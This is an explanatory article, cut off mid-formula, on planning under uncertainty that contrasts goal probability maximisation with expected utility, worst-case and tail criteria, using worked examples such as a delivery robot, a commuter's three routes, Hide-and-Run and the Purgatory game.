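# Why maximising the chance of reaching a goal can be unwise, and how worst-case and tail outcomes should enter an agent's design

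## Why a goal is not enough when outcomes are uncertain

Planning under uncertainty is the part of artificial intelligence and decision theory that deals with choosing actions when their outcomes are not known for sure. The simplest instruction a designer can give a machine is a goal. In a predictable world a goal is enough, because the machine can look for a sequence of actions that achieves it. Poole and Mackworth (2023), in *Planning with Uncertainty*, a chapter of their textbook on artificial intelligence, give an example of why a goal is not enough when outcomes are uncertain. An agent whose only goal is to minimise its probability of injury in a car accident would not get into a car. It would also not walk along a pavement or even go to the ground floor of a building, because each of these raises that probability, however slightly. The goal includes nothing that could outweigh even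 a tiny increase.

An agent facing uncertainty usually cannot guarantee that it will reach its goal, and it can fail in many ways, some much worse than others. A goal only sorts outcomes into successes and failures, so a bruise and a death both count as failures. Poole and Mackworth conclude that the designer has to trade outcomes off against each other. In the typical choice they describe, one action usually has a good result but occasionally a disastrous one, while the alternative leads to both less often and has a mediocre result most of the time. A goal cannot settle that choice because it doesn't specify how good the good result is or how bad the disaster is.

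George Dantzig, the inventor of linear programming, wrote in 1991 that his research had begun with the problem of planning dynamically under uncertainty, and that this problem was still unsolved.

### Agents, policies and outcomes

*Intelligent Agents* (Russell and Norvig, 1995) defines an agent as anything that can be viewed as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through effectors. Examples include people, a robot that sorts parts on a conveyor belt, and a program that opens and closes a refinery's valves. An action is anything the agent can do at a given moment, which often includes doing nothing. A state is the agent's situation, described fully enough to work out what may happen next. For a commuter, "at the station, no train yet" is a state.

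When actions have uncertain results, a fixed list of steps makes a poor plan because the agent may end up in a situation the list does not cover. The agent needs a policy, which is a rule for choosing an action in each situation it may meet. A doctor who orders a painful test is following a policy. The test alone only hurts the patient, but it makes sense because the doctor will use the result to choose the treatment.

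The standard model for such problems is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of moving from one state to another under each action, and a reward or cost for each move. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend on the current state and the chosen action, and on nothing earlier. The textbook's section *Decision Processes* has a homely example about Sam, who decides every weekend whether to party or relax, and who is either healthy or sick. The numbers are Sam's own estimates:

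| State | Action | Probability of being healthy next | Reward now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | Relax | 0.95 | 7 |
| Healthy | Party | 0.7 | 10 |
| Sick | Relax | 0.5 | 0 |
| Sick | Party | 0.1 | 2 |

Partying always gives Sam a higher reward this weekend but makes the following weekends worse. With two states and two actions, there are four possible policies. If each weekend counts for 0.8 of the one before it, the best policy is to party when healthy and relax when sick. When Sam is healthy, partying is only slightly better, worth 35.71 in total compared with 35.10 for relaxing. If the goal were to maximise the chance of being healthy, Sam would relax every weekend, for the same reason that the agent in the car example never leaves the upper floors.

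Here, a goal is a yes-or-no test on outcomes, such as "the parcel arrived" or "the patient survived". An MDP can represent it as a reward for entering a state where the process stops.

Once a policy is fixed, only chance determines the outcome. The policy's outcome distribution lists everything that may happen and the probability of each outcome. Poole and Mackworth (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence 3e, Lecture 12.1*, call this a "lottery". Comparing two policies means comparing their outcome distributions.

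A decision should be judged by the whole list of possible outcomes, which is easy to forget once one of them has happened. In Russell and Norvig's example, a man on the Champs Elysées sees an old friend across the street and, with no traffic nearby, starts to cross. A cargo door that has fallen off an airliner at 33,000 feet crushes him. They argue that his decision was still rational, because crossing would have succeeded most of the time and he could not have foreseen the door. Crossing a busy road without looking is irrational because the risk is too great, even if the walker gets across safely.

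### Utility and expected utility

Comparing lists of outcomes requires giving each outcome a utility, a number that expresses how desirable it is. Existing quantities such as money or time are often poor substitutes because their averages don't reflect people's preferences. Poole and Mackworth ask their students whether they would prefer a million dollars for certain or a fair coin toss between nothing and two million. The average payment is the same, but few people would be indifferent between the two.

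The usual way round this is to define utility through gambles. Give the best outcome 100 and the worst outcome 0. An outcome in between has utility 35 if the agent is indifferent between having it for certain and taking a gamble with a 35% chance of the best outcome and a 65% chance of the worst. Attitudes to risk are then already inside the numbers, and (given some assumptions about consistent preferences) averaging them is legitimate. The average is the expected utility:

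EU(policy) = Σ P(outcome | policy) × u(outcome)

The sum runs over all outcomes, P is the probability of each one under the policy, and u is its utility.

The textbook's section *One-Off Decisions* applies the formula to a delivery robot that has to fetch the mail and may slip and fall down some stairs. The probability of an accident is 0.2 on the short route and 0.01 on the long route, which is slower. The robot can also wear pads, which are heavy and make an accident less severe without changing its probability.

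| Choice | Accident probability | Utility with accident | Utility without | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short way, pads | 0.2 | 35 | 95 | 83 |
| Short way, no pads | 0.2 | 3 | 100 | 80.6 |
| Long way, pads | 0.01 | 30 | 75 | 74.55 |
| Long way, no pads | 0.01 | 0 | 80 | 79.2 |

The expected utility in the first row is 0.2 × 35 + 0.8 × 95 = 83, the highest of the four, so a robot that maximises expected utility puts on the pads and goes the short way. On that route, the pads lower the utility by 5 points when there is no accident and raise it by 32 when there is one. If the designer had only specified the goal "arrive without an accident", the robot would have had no reason to wear the pads, because they do not change how often it meets that goal.

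The ranking depends on the inputs. If the accident probability on the short way were a little above 0.26 instead of 0.2, the long way without pads would rank first. The ranking also depends on whose utilities are used. *One-Off Decisions* notes that in aircraft maintenance the utility function often represents the company's profit, with accidents counted as costs, although one may hope that it is there to maximise safety.

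If every success has utility 1 and every failure has utility 0, expected utility equals the probability of success. So a designer who gives an agent only a goal and tells it to make that goal as likely as possible is still assigning values to outcomes, with all successes valued equally and all failures valued equally.

### The worst case and the tail

An average mixes good and bad outcomes, so a designer may want to look at the bad ones separately. The two common ways of doing this treat probability differently.

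The worst case is the worst outcome that a stated model allows, whatever its probability, so it depends on what the model includes. If a model of crossing a street includes falling cargo doors, the worst case of every crossing is death, even on an empty road. Without them, the worst case of crossing an empty road may be only a wasted minute. Neither model is wrong as such, but a statement about the worst case means little unless the reader knows which model it refers to.

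The tail is the rare, bad end of an outcome distribution. Probabilities matter here because a tail can be thick or thin. A designer can ask how likely the agent is to end up in the tail and how bad outcomes there are on average. Someone who drives to work every day for a year will have many trips in the tail of the traffic distribution, but may never have the worst possible trip.

### A commuter with three ways to work

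*Variations on the Stochastic Shortest Path Problem* (Randour, Raskin and Sankur, 2014) has a small model that is useful for comparing all these ideas on the same numbers. An earlier version appears in *Meet Your Expectations With Guarantees* (Bruyère, Filiot and colleagues, 2013). An employee at home wants to get to work and can drive, cycle or take the train. Each action takes some number of minutes. The journey time is the sum of these minutes up to the first arrival at work, or infinite if the employee never arrives.

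The bicycle always takes 45 minutes. The car takes one minute to get going, and then the driving time depends on traffic. *Reconciling Rationality and Stochasticity* (Randour, 2016) gives driving times of 20, 30 and 70 minutes, with probabilities 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1. The whole trip therefore takes 21, 31 or 71 minutes, and the mean is 0.2 × 21 + 0.7 × 31 + 0.1 × 71 = 33 minutes, which matches the figure Randour and colleagues state. No single trip takes 33 minutes, which is the average the employee would see over many mornings.

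The train is the only option that involves a decision along the way. With probability 9/10 it comes as planned, and the employee is at work after 37 minutes, 35 of them on the train. Otherwise it is late, and the employee can either wait another 3 minutes, after which it again comes with probability 9/10, or go back home and take the car or the bicycle. The same choice arises at every further delay. The employee could adopt a policy of waiting however long it takes, or of giving up after a set number of delays, which requires keeping count. If the employee always waits, the expected number of delays is 1/10 + 1/100 + 1/1000 + …, or 1/9. Each delay adds 3 minutes, so the mean journey time is 37 + 3/9, or about 37.3 minutes.

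| Way to work | Possible times in minutes, with probabilities | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Car | 21 (0.2), 31 (0.7), 71 (0.1) | 33 |
| Bicycle | 45 (1) | 45 |
| Train, always waiting | 37 (0.9), 40 (0.09), 43 (0.009), and so on in steps of 3 minutes, each ten times less likely than the last | about 37.3 |

If the employee's only goal is to get to work, they have no reason to prefer any of the three options in the table, because each succeeds with probability 1. (The train could in principle be delayed forever, but the probability of that is zero.) The options differ in how long they take, both on average and on bad mornings. The car takes 71 minutes in heavy traffic, which happens one morning in ten. The train takes more than 40 minutes only one time in a hundred, but its travel time has no upper limit because another delay is always possible. The bicycle always takes 45 minutes, so its worst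 case is the same as its mean.

The best way to get to work in this table depends on the criterion, and the right criterion may depend on the occasion. In Randour's example, someone deciding whether to buy a car or a yearly train pass can sensibly reason about averages, but on the morning of a very important meeting the same person may accept a journey that takes a few minutes longer on average if it guarantees they won't be late.

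This is a toy model in which the probabilities are given, which they never are in practice. Randour and colleagues call the train's 9/10 probability a simplified model of the railway, and point out that the railway would behave quite differently on some days, such as during a strike.

### The questions a designer has to answer

For a real agent the designer must produce something like the commuter's table before choosing from it. Some questions come up whatever the application, and it helps to take them in this order:

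1. Can any policy guarantee the goal, and under which assumptions about the environment?
2. If none can, is the policy with the highest chance of success one that anybody would want, considering what success costs and what its failures are like?
3. What is each outcome worth, with the different kinds of failure valued separately?
4. Should the worst case decide the matter, and the worst case according to which model?
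5. How much weight should the tail get, and how can the designer measure it or put a limit on it?
6. If the agent learns its policy from rewards, which rewards will lead it to the behaviour that the designer had in mind?
7. How can anyone estimate the probability of a disaster, or test for it, when it is so rare that it may not happen once in all the trials?

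## Finding out whether the goal can be guaranteed

It makes sense to look for a guarantee first, because if some policies are certain to reach the goal, the designer can stop worrying about failure and compare them by cost, as the commuter can. *Concurrent Reachability Games* (de Alfaro, Henzinger and Kupferman, 2007) distinguishes three meanings of "certain". The paper is about games in which a player tries to reach a target state and an opponent tries to prevent it. The opponent stands for whatever the designer does not control, such as a rival or the physical system that a controller has to steer.

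### Three strengths of guarantee

A policy reaches the goal surely if it does so in every possible run. Cycling is such a policy for the commuter, who gets to work in 45 minutes whatever happens.

A policy reaches the goal almost surely if it does so with probability 1. Always waiting for the train is an example, because endless delays are possible but have probability zero.

Against an opponent, a player may have to randomise to get even this much. In each round of the game Left-or-Right, the player throws a snowball at one of two windows while the opponent simultaneously chooses one to stand behind. If the player's policy fixes the windows in advance, an opponent could always stand behind the other one. If the player tosses a fair coin in each round, the snowball hits with probability 1/2 whatever the opponent does. The chance that every throw has missed is 1 in 1,024 after ten rounds,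 and it shrinks towards zero as the game goes on.

The weakest guarantee is limit-sure: the player can bring the probability of success as close to 1 as they like, but never to 1. The standard example is Hide-and-Run, which de Alfaro and colleagues call Hide-or-Run. The player is hiding behind a small hill and wants to get home dry. The opponent has a single snowball. In each round the player hides or runs, and the opponent simultaneously waits or throws:

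| | Opponent waits | Opponent throws |
|---|---|---|
| **Player hides** | Another round | The snowball is gone and the player gets home |
| **Player runs** | The player gets home | The player gets wet and loses |

Suppose the player runs with probability p in each round. If the opponent throws in the first round, the snowball hits with probability p. If the opponent throws in a later round, the player may already be home, so the chance of a hit is smaller. If the opponent never throws, the player eventually runs and gets home. The player therefore wins with probability at least 1 − p against any opponent. Running with probability 0.01 gives at least a 99% chance of winning, and running with probability 0.001 gives at least 99.9%.

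No value of p guarantees a 100% chance of reaching the goal. If p = 0, the player never runs, and the opponent can wait for ever. If p is above 0, an opponent who throws at once has a chance of hitting. There is therefore no best policy, because a smaller positive p is always better. But a smaller p also means a longer wait, since against an opponent who only waits, the player spends 1/p rounds behind the hill on average.

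De Alfaro and colleagues work out what each guarantee implies about time, counted in rounds:

| Guarantee | What the player can secure | Example | Time to the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sure | The goal in every run | Bicycle | At most the number of states |
| Almost sure | Probability 1 | Always waiting for the train | No upper limit, but a finite average |
| Limit-sure only | Any probability below 1 | Hide-and-Run | No upper limit and no finite bound on the average |

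The gap between almost sure and limit-sure comes from the two sides choosing at the same moment. It disappears if they take turns, or in a Markov decision process (MDP), where the agent faces only chance. A designer whose model is an MDP therefore only has to distinguish sure from almost sure.

### Computing the guarantee on a small model

A model with five states is small enough to work out both guarantees by hand. In this invented example, a delivery robot must take a parcel to an office. It may start in the yard or at the lift, and if it falls over, it breaks and stays where it is.

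| State | Action | Possible next states |
|---|---|---|
| Yard | Ramp | Lift (0.9), Broken (0.1) |
| Yard | Lawn | Corridor (0.5), Yard (0.3), Broken (0.2) |
| Lift | Wait | Corridor (0.8), Lift (0.2) |
| Lift | Stairs | Corridor (0.95), Broken (0.05) |
| Corridor | Drive | Office (1) |

To find the states from which the robot surely reaches the office, de Alfaro and colleagues work backwards from the goal:

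1. Start with a set that contains only the goal.
2. Add every state that has an action whose possible results all lie in the set already. (If there is an opponent, this has to hold for every move the opponent could make.)
3. Repeat until there is nothing left to add.

The set starts as {Office}. Corridor joins it because Drive always leads to the office. Lift does not join, because Wait may leave the robot at the lift and Stairs may break it. Both actions in the yard can break the robot, so Yard stays out too. The computation stops with {Office, Corridor}.

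The almost-sure states take a little more work, because the robot may now rely on luck that is bound to come eventually. The computation starts with all the states and removes some:

1. Remove every state from which the robot cannot reach the goal, whatever it does.
2. Remove every action that might lead to a removed state, and every state that has no action left. Repeat this step until it removes nothing more.
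3. With fewer actions available, the robot may now be stuck somewhere else. If so, go back to step 1 using only the remaining actions.

In this example, the procedure first removes Broken. It then removes the actions Ramp, Lawn and Stairs, which can all lead to Broken, and the state Yard, which is left with no action. Lift still has Wait and Corridor still has Drive, which together lead to the office, so the almost-sure states are Lift, Corridor and Office. If the lift were permanently out of order, waiting would keep the robot safe but never get it to the office, so step 3 would remove Lift as well.

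As de Alfaro and colleagues point out, both computations need to know only whether each probability is 0, 1 or something in between. If the lift came with probability 0.3 instead of 0.8, the answer would be the same. Both computations are also fast. The time to find the sure states grows in proportion to the size of the model, and the time to find the almost-sure states grows at most with its square.

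For a robot in the yard there is no guarantee, so the next thing to find out is its highest possible chance of success. Randour and colleagues give a linear program for this, that is, a problem of minimising a sum under linear constraints. It has one unknown x(s) for each state s:

minimise Σ x(s), subject to

- x(s) = 1 if s is the goal
- x(s) = 0 if the goal cannot be reached from s
- x(s) ≥ Σ P(s′ | s, a) × x(s′) for every other state s and every action a available there

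The last line requires each state's number to be at least as high as the chance of success that any of its actions offers. Minimising then pushes the number down until it rests on the best action. For the robot, x(Office) = 1 and x(Broken) = 0, and the other constraints are:

- Drive: x(Corridor) ≥ 1
- Wait: x(Lift) ≥ 0.8 × x(Corridor) + 0.2 × x(Lift), which simplifies to x(Lift) ≥ x(Corridor)
- Stairs: x(Lift) ≥ 0.95 × x(Corridor)
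- Ramp: x(Yard) ≥ 0.9 × x(Lift)
- Lawn: x(Yard) ≥ 0.5 × x(Corridor) + 0.3 × x(Yard), which simplifies to x(Yard) ≥ 0.714 × x(Corridor)

The smallest numbers that satisfy all of these are 1 for Corridor, 1 for Lift and 0.9 for Yard. In each state, the designer chooses the action that attains that state's number, which gives the policy of taking the ramp, waiting for the lift and then driving. No policy gets the parcel from the yard to the office with a probability above 0.9.

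Most software does the last part differently. Hartmanns, Junges and colleagues (2026), in *The revised practitioner's guide to MDP model checking algorithms*, report that most entrants in tool competitions rely on variants of value iteration. This method starts with 1 for the goal and 0 everywhere else, and recomputes each state from its best action again and again. After k rounds, each number is the highest probability of reaching the goal within k moves:

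| Rounds | Corridor | Lift | Yard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.99 | 0.855 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.998 | 0.891 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.9996 | 0.898 |

Value iteration needs exponential time in the worst case, whereas Hartmanns and colleagues note that a linear program can be solved in polynomial time. Value iteration is usually faster in practice, but it is hard to know when to stop. Programs usually stop when two successive rounds give nearly the same numbers. Grobelna, Křetínský and Weininger (2025) warn in *Stopping Criteria for Value Iteration on Concurrent Stochastic Reachability and Safety Games* that the result can then be arbitrarily far from the correct answer. Suppose the lift came only once in a million tries and there were no stairs. The number for Lift would rise by at most a millionth per round, so the program might stop near 0 when the correct answer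 is 1.

To fix this, we can compute a second sequence that comes down from above, and stop when the two sequences meet. But the upper sequence can get stuck. If the robot could also choose to stand still in the yard, x(Yard) = 1 would be consistent with itself, because standing still in a state worth 1 is worth 1, and the upper sequence would stay at 1 forever. Researchers solved this for MDPs by treating such loops separately. For games with simultaneous moves, two published solutions were flawed, and Grobelna and colleagues gave the first valid stopping rule in 2025.

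### Dead ends

The state Broken is a dead end, which *A Theory of Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead Ends* (Kolobov, Mausam and Weld, 2012) defines as a state from which the highest probability of reaching the goal is 0. A small change to the backward computation finds all dead ends. The designer adds a state to the set when an action has any chance of leading into the set, rather than only when an action is certain to do so. Starting from Office, this adds Corridor, then Lift and Yard. Broken is never added, and any state still outside the set at the end is a dead end.

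Verification software does this search before any arithmetic. *Efficient computation of exact solutions for quantitative model checking* (2012) describes it as a preprocessing step that leaves only the "maybe" states for the linear program. *Probabilistic Model Checking and Autonomy* (2021) describes a graph analysis that also identifies the states with probability 1. In the robot example, Yard is then the only state whose probability needs calculating.

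Broken is easy to recognise as a dead end because the robot cannot do anything there. Other dead ends are harder to spot. A robot that has gone through a one-way door into the wrong building can still drive from room to room, so each room looks like an ordinary state with several actions. Kolobov and colleagues note that in a large planning problem it can be difficult even to establish that there are no dead ends.

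Whether a dead end matters depends on where the agent starts. Kolobov and colleagues call dead ends avoidable if the starting state is known and at least one policy reaches the goal from there with probability 1, and unavoidable if no policy does. Broken is avoidable for a robot that starts at the lift, because it can wait for the lift instead of risking the stairs. It is unavoidable for a robot that starts in the yard, because both ways out carry a risk of falling.

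This distinction determines whether the designer can still choose a policy by its expected cost. Suppose every move takes one minute. From the lift, the robot waits 1/0.8 = 1.25 minutes on average and then drives down the corridor for one minute, so its expected time is 2.25 minutes. A robot that takes the stairs ends up broken with probability 0.05. A broken robot never arrives, so its time to the goal is infinite, and any positive probability of an infinite time makes the expected time infinite. Minimising expected time therefore makes the robot wait for the lift, which also avoids the dead end.

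From the yard, the same calculation is useless because it ranks all policies equally, although some succeed much more often than others. The ramp leaves the robot broken with probability 0.1 and the lawn with probability 0.286, so both have an infinite expected time, as does every other policy, including any mixture of the two. Kolobov and colleagues give the example of planning an ascent of Mount Everest. Every route carries some risk of death, so if the climbers count death as an infinite cost, all routes have the same infinite expected cost.

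If the clock stops when the robot breaks, a fall counts as a quick end to the journey. From the lift, the stairs would then take 1 + 0.95 × 1 = 1.95 minutes on average, compared with 2.25 minutes for waiting, so the robot would take a risk it could have avoided entirely. The designer has to specify how bad a dead end is, for instance by giving it a finite penalty, or use a criterion other than expected cost.

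### Purgatory

A limit-sure guarantee can have almost no practical value, even though a 99.9999% chance of success is enough for most purposes. In *Winning concurrent reachability games requires doubly-exponential patience*, Hansen, Koucký and Miltersen construct a game that shows this. They present it as a riddle about Dante trying to climb the seven terraces of Purgatory.

Dante starts on terrace 1. Each day, Lucifer hides a penny with heads or tails up, and Dante guesses which.

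- If Dante guesses correctly, he moves up one terrace the next morning. From terrace 7 he moves up to Paradise and wins.
- If he wrongly guesses heads, he goes back to terrace 1.
- If he wrongly guesses tails, the game is over and he has lost Paradise for ever.

With a single terrace, this game is Hide-and-Run. Guessing tails corresponds to running and guessing heads to hiding, so if Dante guesses tails with probability p, he wins with probability at least 1 − p.

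Two terraces are enough to show why Dante can still get as close to certainty as he likes. Let ε be the chance of failure that he is prepared to accept. He guesses tails with probability ε² on terrace 1 and with probability ε/(1 + ε) on terrace 2. Once these numbers are fixed, Lucifer gains nothing by randomising, so there are only two cases to check on terrace 2:

- Lucifer always hides heads there. Dante gets past terrace 1 with probability at least 1 − ε² and then guesses heads with probability 1/(1 + ε). The product is 1 − ε.
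- Lucifer always hides tails there. Dante then needs to guess tails on terrace 2, and each failure to do so sends him back to the bottom. On each attempt he is lost on terrace 1 with probability at most ε², and he reaches Paradise with probability at least (1 − ε²) × ε/(1 + ε) = ε − ε². So his overall chance of being lost is at most ε²/(ε² + ε − ε²) = ε.

Either way he fails with probability at most ε, and ε can be as small as he likes. Game theorists express this by saying that the value of the game is 1. Hansen and colleagues extend the argument one terrace at a time. The second case explains the cost of doing so: Dante passes through the lower terraces again and again, so the risk he takes there on each attempt has to be tiny even compared with his small chance of finishing. As a result, the probability of guessing tails on each terrace has to be roughly the square of the probability on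 the terrace above. For seven terraces and a 3/4 chance of Paradise, their formulas give:

| Terrace | Probability of guessing tails |
|---|---|
| 7 | 1 in 5 |
| 6 | 1 in 17 |
| 5 | 1 in 257 |
| 4 | 1 in 65,537 |
| 3 | about 1 in 4.3 × 10⁹ |
| 2 | about 1 in 1.8 × 10¹⁹ |
| 1 | about 1 in 3.4 × 10³⁸ |

If Lucifer always hides tails on terrace 1, Dante cannot leave it until he guesses tails, which with these numbers takes about 3.4 × 10³⁸ days on average.

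Hansen and colleagues prove that any policy that secures a 3/4 chance must at some point use a probability of at most (1/12)³², or about 1 in 3.4 × 10³⁴. (They print the figure as 3.4 × 10⁻³⁴, which is about ten times too large.) The idea of the proof is that Lucifer looks for the highest terrace on which Dante guesses tails too often. He hides heads on that terrace and below, and tails above it. Dante then runs a real risk of being caught on that terrace, and to finish he has to make a series of unlikely guesses further up. The proof also covers policies that adapt to what Lucifer does.

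They use a slightly weaker version of this bound to show that Lucifer can make the game last more than 2 × 10²⁷ years with a probability of at least 1%. The expected length of the game is then at least 2 × 10²⁵ years, whereas the universe is less than 10¹¹ years old. Even if they played one round per nanosecond instead of one per day, the expected length would still exceed the age of the universe.

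Dante can reach Paradise much sooner if he accepts a smaller chance of getting there. If he tosses a fair coin every day, he reaches it within a week with probability 1/128. But to secure a chance of 1/2, he must at some point give some action a probability of 1 in 65,536 or less. Hansen and colleagues conclude that the game is not winnable in practice, although Dante can win it almost surely in the informal sense of the phrase.

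A designer who applied the limit-sure test of de Alfaro and colleagues to Purgatory would quickly find, correctly, that the value is 1 on every terrace, but would not learn the waiting time. Purgatory is not unusual among games of its kind in how fast the difficulty grows. *Strategy Complexity of Concurrent Stochastic Games with Safety and Reachability Objectives* (Chatterjee, Hansen and Ibsen-Jensen, 2015) describes a variant called Purgatory Duel, in which a coin toss before each attempt decides who must escape and who guards. Both sides need tiny probabilities to play well in the duel, whereas Lucifer can play well without them in the original game.

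### What a guarantee leaves out

A guarantee holds only for the model used to compute it. As the lift example showed, the yes-or-no guarantees still hold when the model's probabilities are wrong, but they can fail when the model omits a possible event. Suppose that each call carries a one-in-a-million chance that the lift breaks down for good. The robot then no longer reaches the office from the lift with probability 1, because waiting may leave it stranded and the stairs may break it. A designer who left the breakdown out of the model would still compute a guarantee. The highest success probability is more fragile, since a wrong probability in the model can change it. If the robot fell on the ramp with probability 0.2 instead of 0.1, its best chance from the yard would be 0.8 instead of 0.9. Randour and colleagues warn that policies computed in this way fit the exact probabilities in the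 model, which often describe only the system's average behaviour.

In a game, the model also includes what the opponent can know. Flipping a coin works in Left-or-Right because the opponent chooses a window without seeing the result. An opponent who could see it would always stand behind the other window, and the snowball would never hit.

Even if the model is right, reaching the goal with probability 1 doesn't limit how long it takes. When the robot is at the lift, waiting is the only policy that gets it to the office with probability 1. But if the parcel has to arrive within two minutes, waiting succeeds with probability 0.8 and the stairs succeed with probability 0.95, so the robot should take the stairs. A designer who cares about a deadline has to include it in the goal. Randour and colleagues do this by making the time used so far part of the state, so that "at the office within two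 minutes" becomes an ordinary goal and the same linear program applies. With that goal, no policy succeeds with probability 1 from the lift.

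## When maximising the chance of success is a mistake

If no policy is certain to reach the goal, the designer can still look for the one most likely to reach it, as the linear program did for the robot in the yard. Planning researchers call this criterion MAXPROB. An agent that uses only this criterion is a probability-maximiser.

As the first section showed, an agent that maximises its chance of success makes the same choices as an expected-utility maximiser that values every success at 1 and every failure at 0. Haddawy and Hanks (1998), in *Utility Models for Goal-Directed, Decision-Theoretic Planners*, conclude that other utilities always lead to those choices only if they also have just two values, one for all successes and a lower one for all failures. If some successes are better than others, or some failures are worse than others, a probability-maximiser ranks some possible plans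 in the wrong order.

### Why the successes must all be equal, and the failures too

Haddawy and Hanks proved this in a 1990 paper. The idea is that if every success is worth S and every failure a lower F, a plan's expected utility is F + p × (S − F), where p is its chance of success. This rises with p, so any two such values rank plans in the same way as 1 and 0.

Now suppose that successes differ. A tidy success is worth 100, a shabby one 90, and a failure 0. One plan leads to a shabby success for certain, and another leads to a tidy success with probability 0.95 and otherwise fails. The first plan has the higher chance of success, but its expected utility is 90, against 95 for the second. The numbers don't have to be this favourable. Let the two successes be worth a and b, with a above b, and the failure f. Then a probability p of the better success beats a slightly higher probability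 p + d of the worse one whenever

p × (a − b) > d × (b − f)

However small the gap between a and b, this holds if d is small enough.

Failures can also differ in value. Suppose success is worth 100, a mild failure 50 and a disaster 0. A plan that succeeds with probability 0.91 and otherwise ends in disaster has an expected utility of 91. A plan that succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise fails mildly has an expected utility of 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 50 = 95, so it is the better plan even though it is less likely to succeed.

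So before using success probability, a designer can ask whether anybody would prefer some successes to others, or some failures to others. Usually somebody would. *Preferential Semantics for Goals* (Wellman and Doyle, 1991) uses a stock example from planning research, a hungry monkey whose goal is to have bananas. The monkey may get many bananas or few, good or bad ones, soon or late, and it may slip on a peel along the way, so many outcomes in which it has bananas are worse than many in which it has none.

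Wellman and Doyle propose reading a goal as a preference with everything else held equal. On this reading, the monkey would rather have bananas than not, given the same effort and bruises. A plan that reaches the goal can still leave the monkey worse off, because the plan may also change those other things.

Haddawy and Hanks give examples of everyday instructions that a plain goal cannot express, such as fetching three books from the library but bringing two if the third is out, or running errands without using much fuel. Most planning programs of the time still worked with plain goals. In the proceedings of three planning conferences held between 1992 and 1996, Haddawy and Hanks found 67 papers with a planning algorithm and a clear definition of success. In 55 of them, reaching the goal was the only criterion for a plan's success. Plain goals were practical because a program can work backwards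 from a goal to the actions that would achieve it, whereas an arbitrary utility function gives it no such starting point.

### Paying any price for a little more certainty

A traveller has a flight at 6 pm and has to decide when to leave for the airport. The University of Washington lecture *A little bit of planning followed by uncertainty* gives made-up probabilities of arriving in time for different departure times, shown in the first two columns below. The third column, calculated from the first two, shows how bad missing the flight has to be, measured in time spent waiting, before leaving at that time is better than leaving at the time in the row above.

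| Leave before 6 pm by | Chance of arriving in time | Worth it if missing the flight is as bad as |
|---|---|---|
| 20 minutes | 0.05 | |
| 30 minutes | 0.25 | 50 minutes of waiting |
| 45 minutes | 0.50 | 1 hour |
| 60 minutes | 0.75 | 1 hour |
| 120 minutes | 0.98 | about 4 hours 20 minutes |
| 1 day | 0.99999 | about 1,100 hours |

A probability-maximiser leaves a day ahead, because 0.99999 is the highest number in the second column. Compared with leaving 120 minutes ahead, this costs another 24 − 2 = 22 hours and raises the chance of catching the flight by 0.99999 − 0.98 = 0.01999. If missing the flight is as bad as M hours of waiting, the extra 22 hours pay off only if

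0.01999 × M > 22, which means M > 22 / 0.01999 ≈ 1,100 hours

That is about 46 days. A traveller might put the loss that high if missing the plane meant missing a wedding, but not if it only meant taking the next one. The calculation gives every hour of waiting the same weight, so the threshold is higher still if a night on an airport bench is worse than the same number of hours spread over many trips.

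The table also shows that the traveller doesn't need to know M precisely. Leaving 120 minutes ahead is the best of the six choices for any M between about 4 hours 20 minutes and 1,100 hours, so in this case a very rough value for failure is enough to rule out spending the night at the airport.

Letting the agent consider waiting time only as a tie-breaker would not help. Under such a lexicographic rule (one that uses a second criterion only when options tie on the first), the traveller would still go to the airport a day early, because 0.98 and 0.99999 are not a tie. This matters in the river-crossing problem in the next section. The table's one-day cutoff is also arbitrary. If leaving two days ahead gave a chance of 0.999999, a probability-maximiser would leave then. Dante faces the same trade-off in Purgatory, where a high chance of Paradise requires a wait longer than the age of the universe.

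### A deadline that changes the choice

In the flight example, the drawback of succeeding was the time spent waiting. The commuter's problem is how late the employee arrives on mornings when something goes wrong.

Randour and colleagues suppose that the employee wants a probability of, say, 95% of reaching work within 40 minutes. The probability is 99% by train, provided the employee waits for it, 90% by car and zero by bicycle. They describe maximising the probability of a short journey as the better criterion for a risk-averse person. With this deadline it works as intended, because it favours the train over the car, which takes 71 minutes in heavy traffic.

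If the deadline is 35 minutes instead, neither the train nor the bicycle can arrive in time, because the train needs at least 37 minutes and the bicycle needs 45. The car still arrives in time with probability 0.9, so a probability-maximiser takes the car. Travel conditions have not changed, but shortening the deadline by five minutes has made a previously cautious criterion select the option with the worst mornings.

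The journey times from the first section give the chance of success for other deadlines too:

| Deadline | Car | Train, always waiting | Bicycle | Highest chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | Car |
| 35 minutes | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | Car |
| 38 minutes | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | Car or train |
| 40 minutes | 0.9 | 0.99 | 0 | Train |
| 45 minutes | 0.9 | 0.999 | 1 | Bicycle |

The row for 38 minutes shows most clearly how failures can differ in severity. The car and the train each miss the deadline one morning in ten, so a probability-maximiser has no reason to prefer either. But when the train misses it, the employee is usually 2 minutes late, and when the car misses it, they are 33 minutes late.

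With the 35-minute deadline, whether the car is a mistake depends on the consequences of being late. If the employee has an exam and the doors close after 35 minutes, arriving 2 minutes late is as bad as arriving 36 minutes late, so the car is the right choice. If instead each extra minute of lateness does the same harm, the train is better. It is late every day, but only by about 2.3 minutes on average, while the car is 36 minutes late with probability 0.1, which averages 3.6 minutes. If the boss overlooks a couple of minutes and minds only long delays, the train is better by a wide margin.

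A deadline is often just a number chosen for convenience. The exam's 35-minute deadline matters because the doors close then. When nothing happens at the deadline, a policy that depends on the exact minute is hard to justify.

### Long shots

A gambler has 100 dollars, wants 200, and can bet on red at an American roulette wheel. Eighteen of the 38 pockets are red, so each bet wins with probability 18/38, or about 0.474, and pays even money. Bold play, which Lester Dubins and Leonard Savage analysed in their book *How to Gamble If You Must*, gives the best chance of reaching the target. The probability website Random Services defines it as always betting the smaller of what the gambler has and what the gambler still needs. Here that means a single bet of 100 dollars.

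This may seem reckless, and betting one dollar at a time may seem prudent. But with one-dollar bets, the chance of getting from k dollars to n before running out is, according to Random Services,

(1 − rᵏ) / (1 − rⁿ), where r is the chance of losing a bet divided by the chance of winning it

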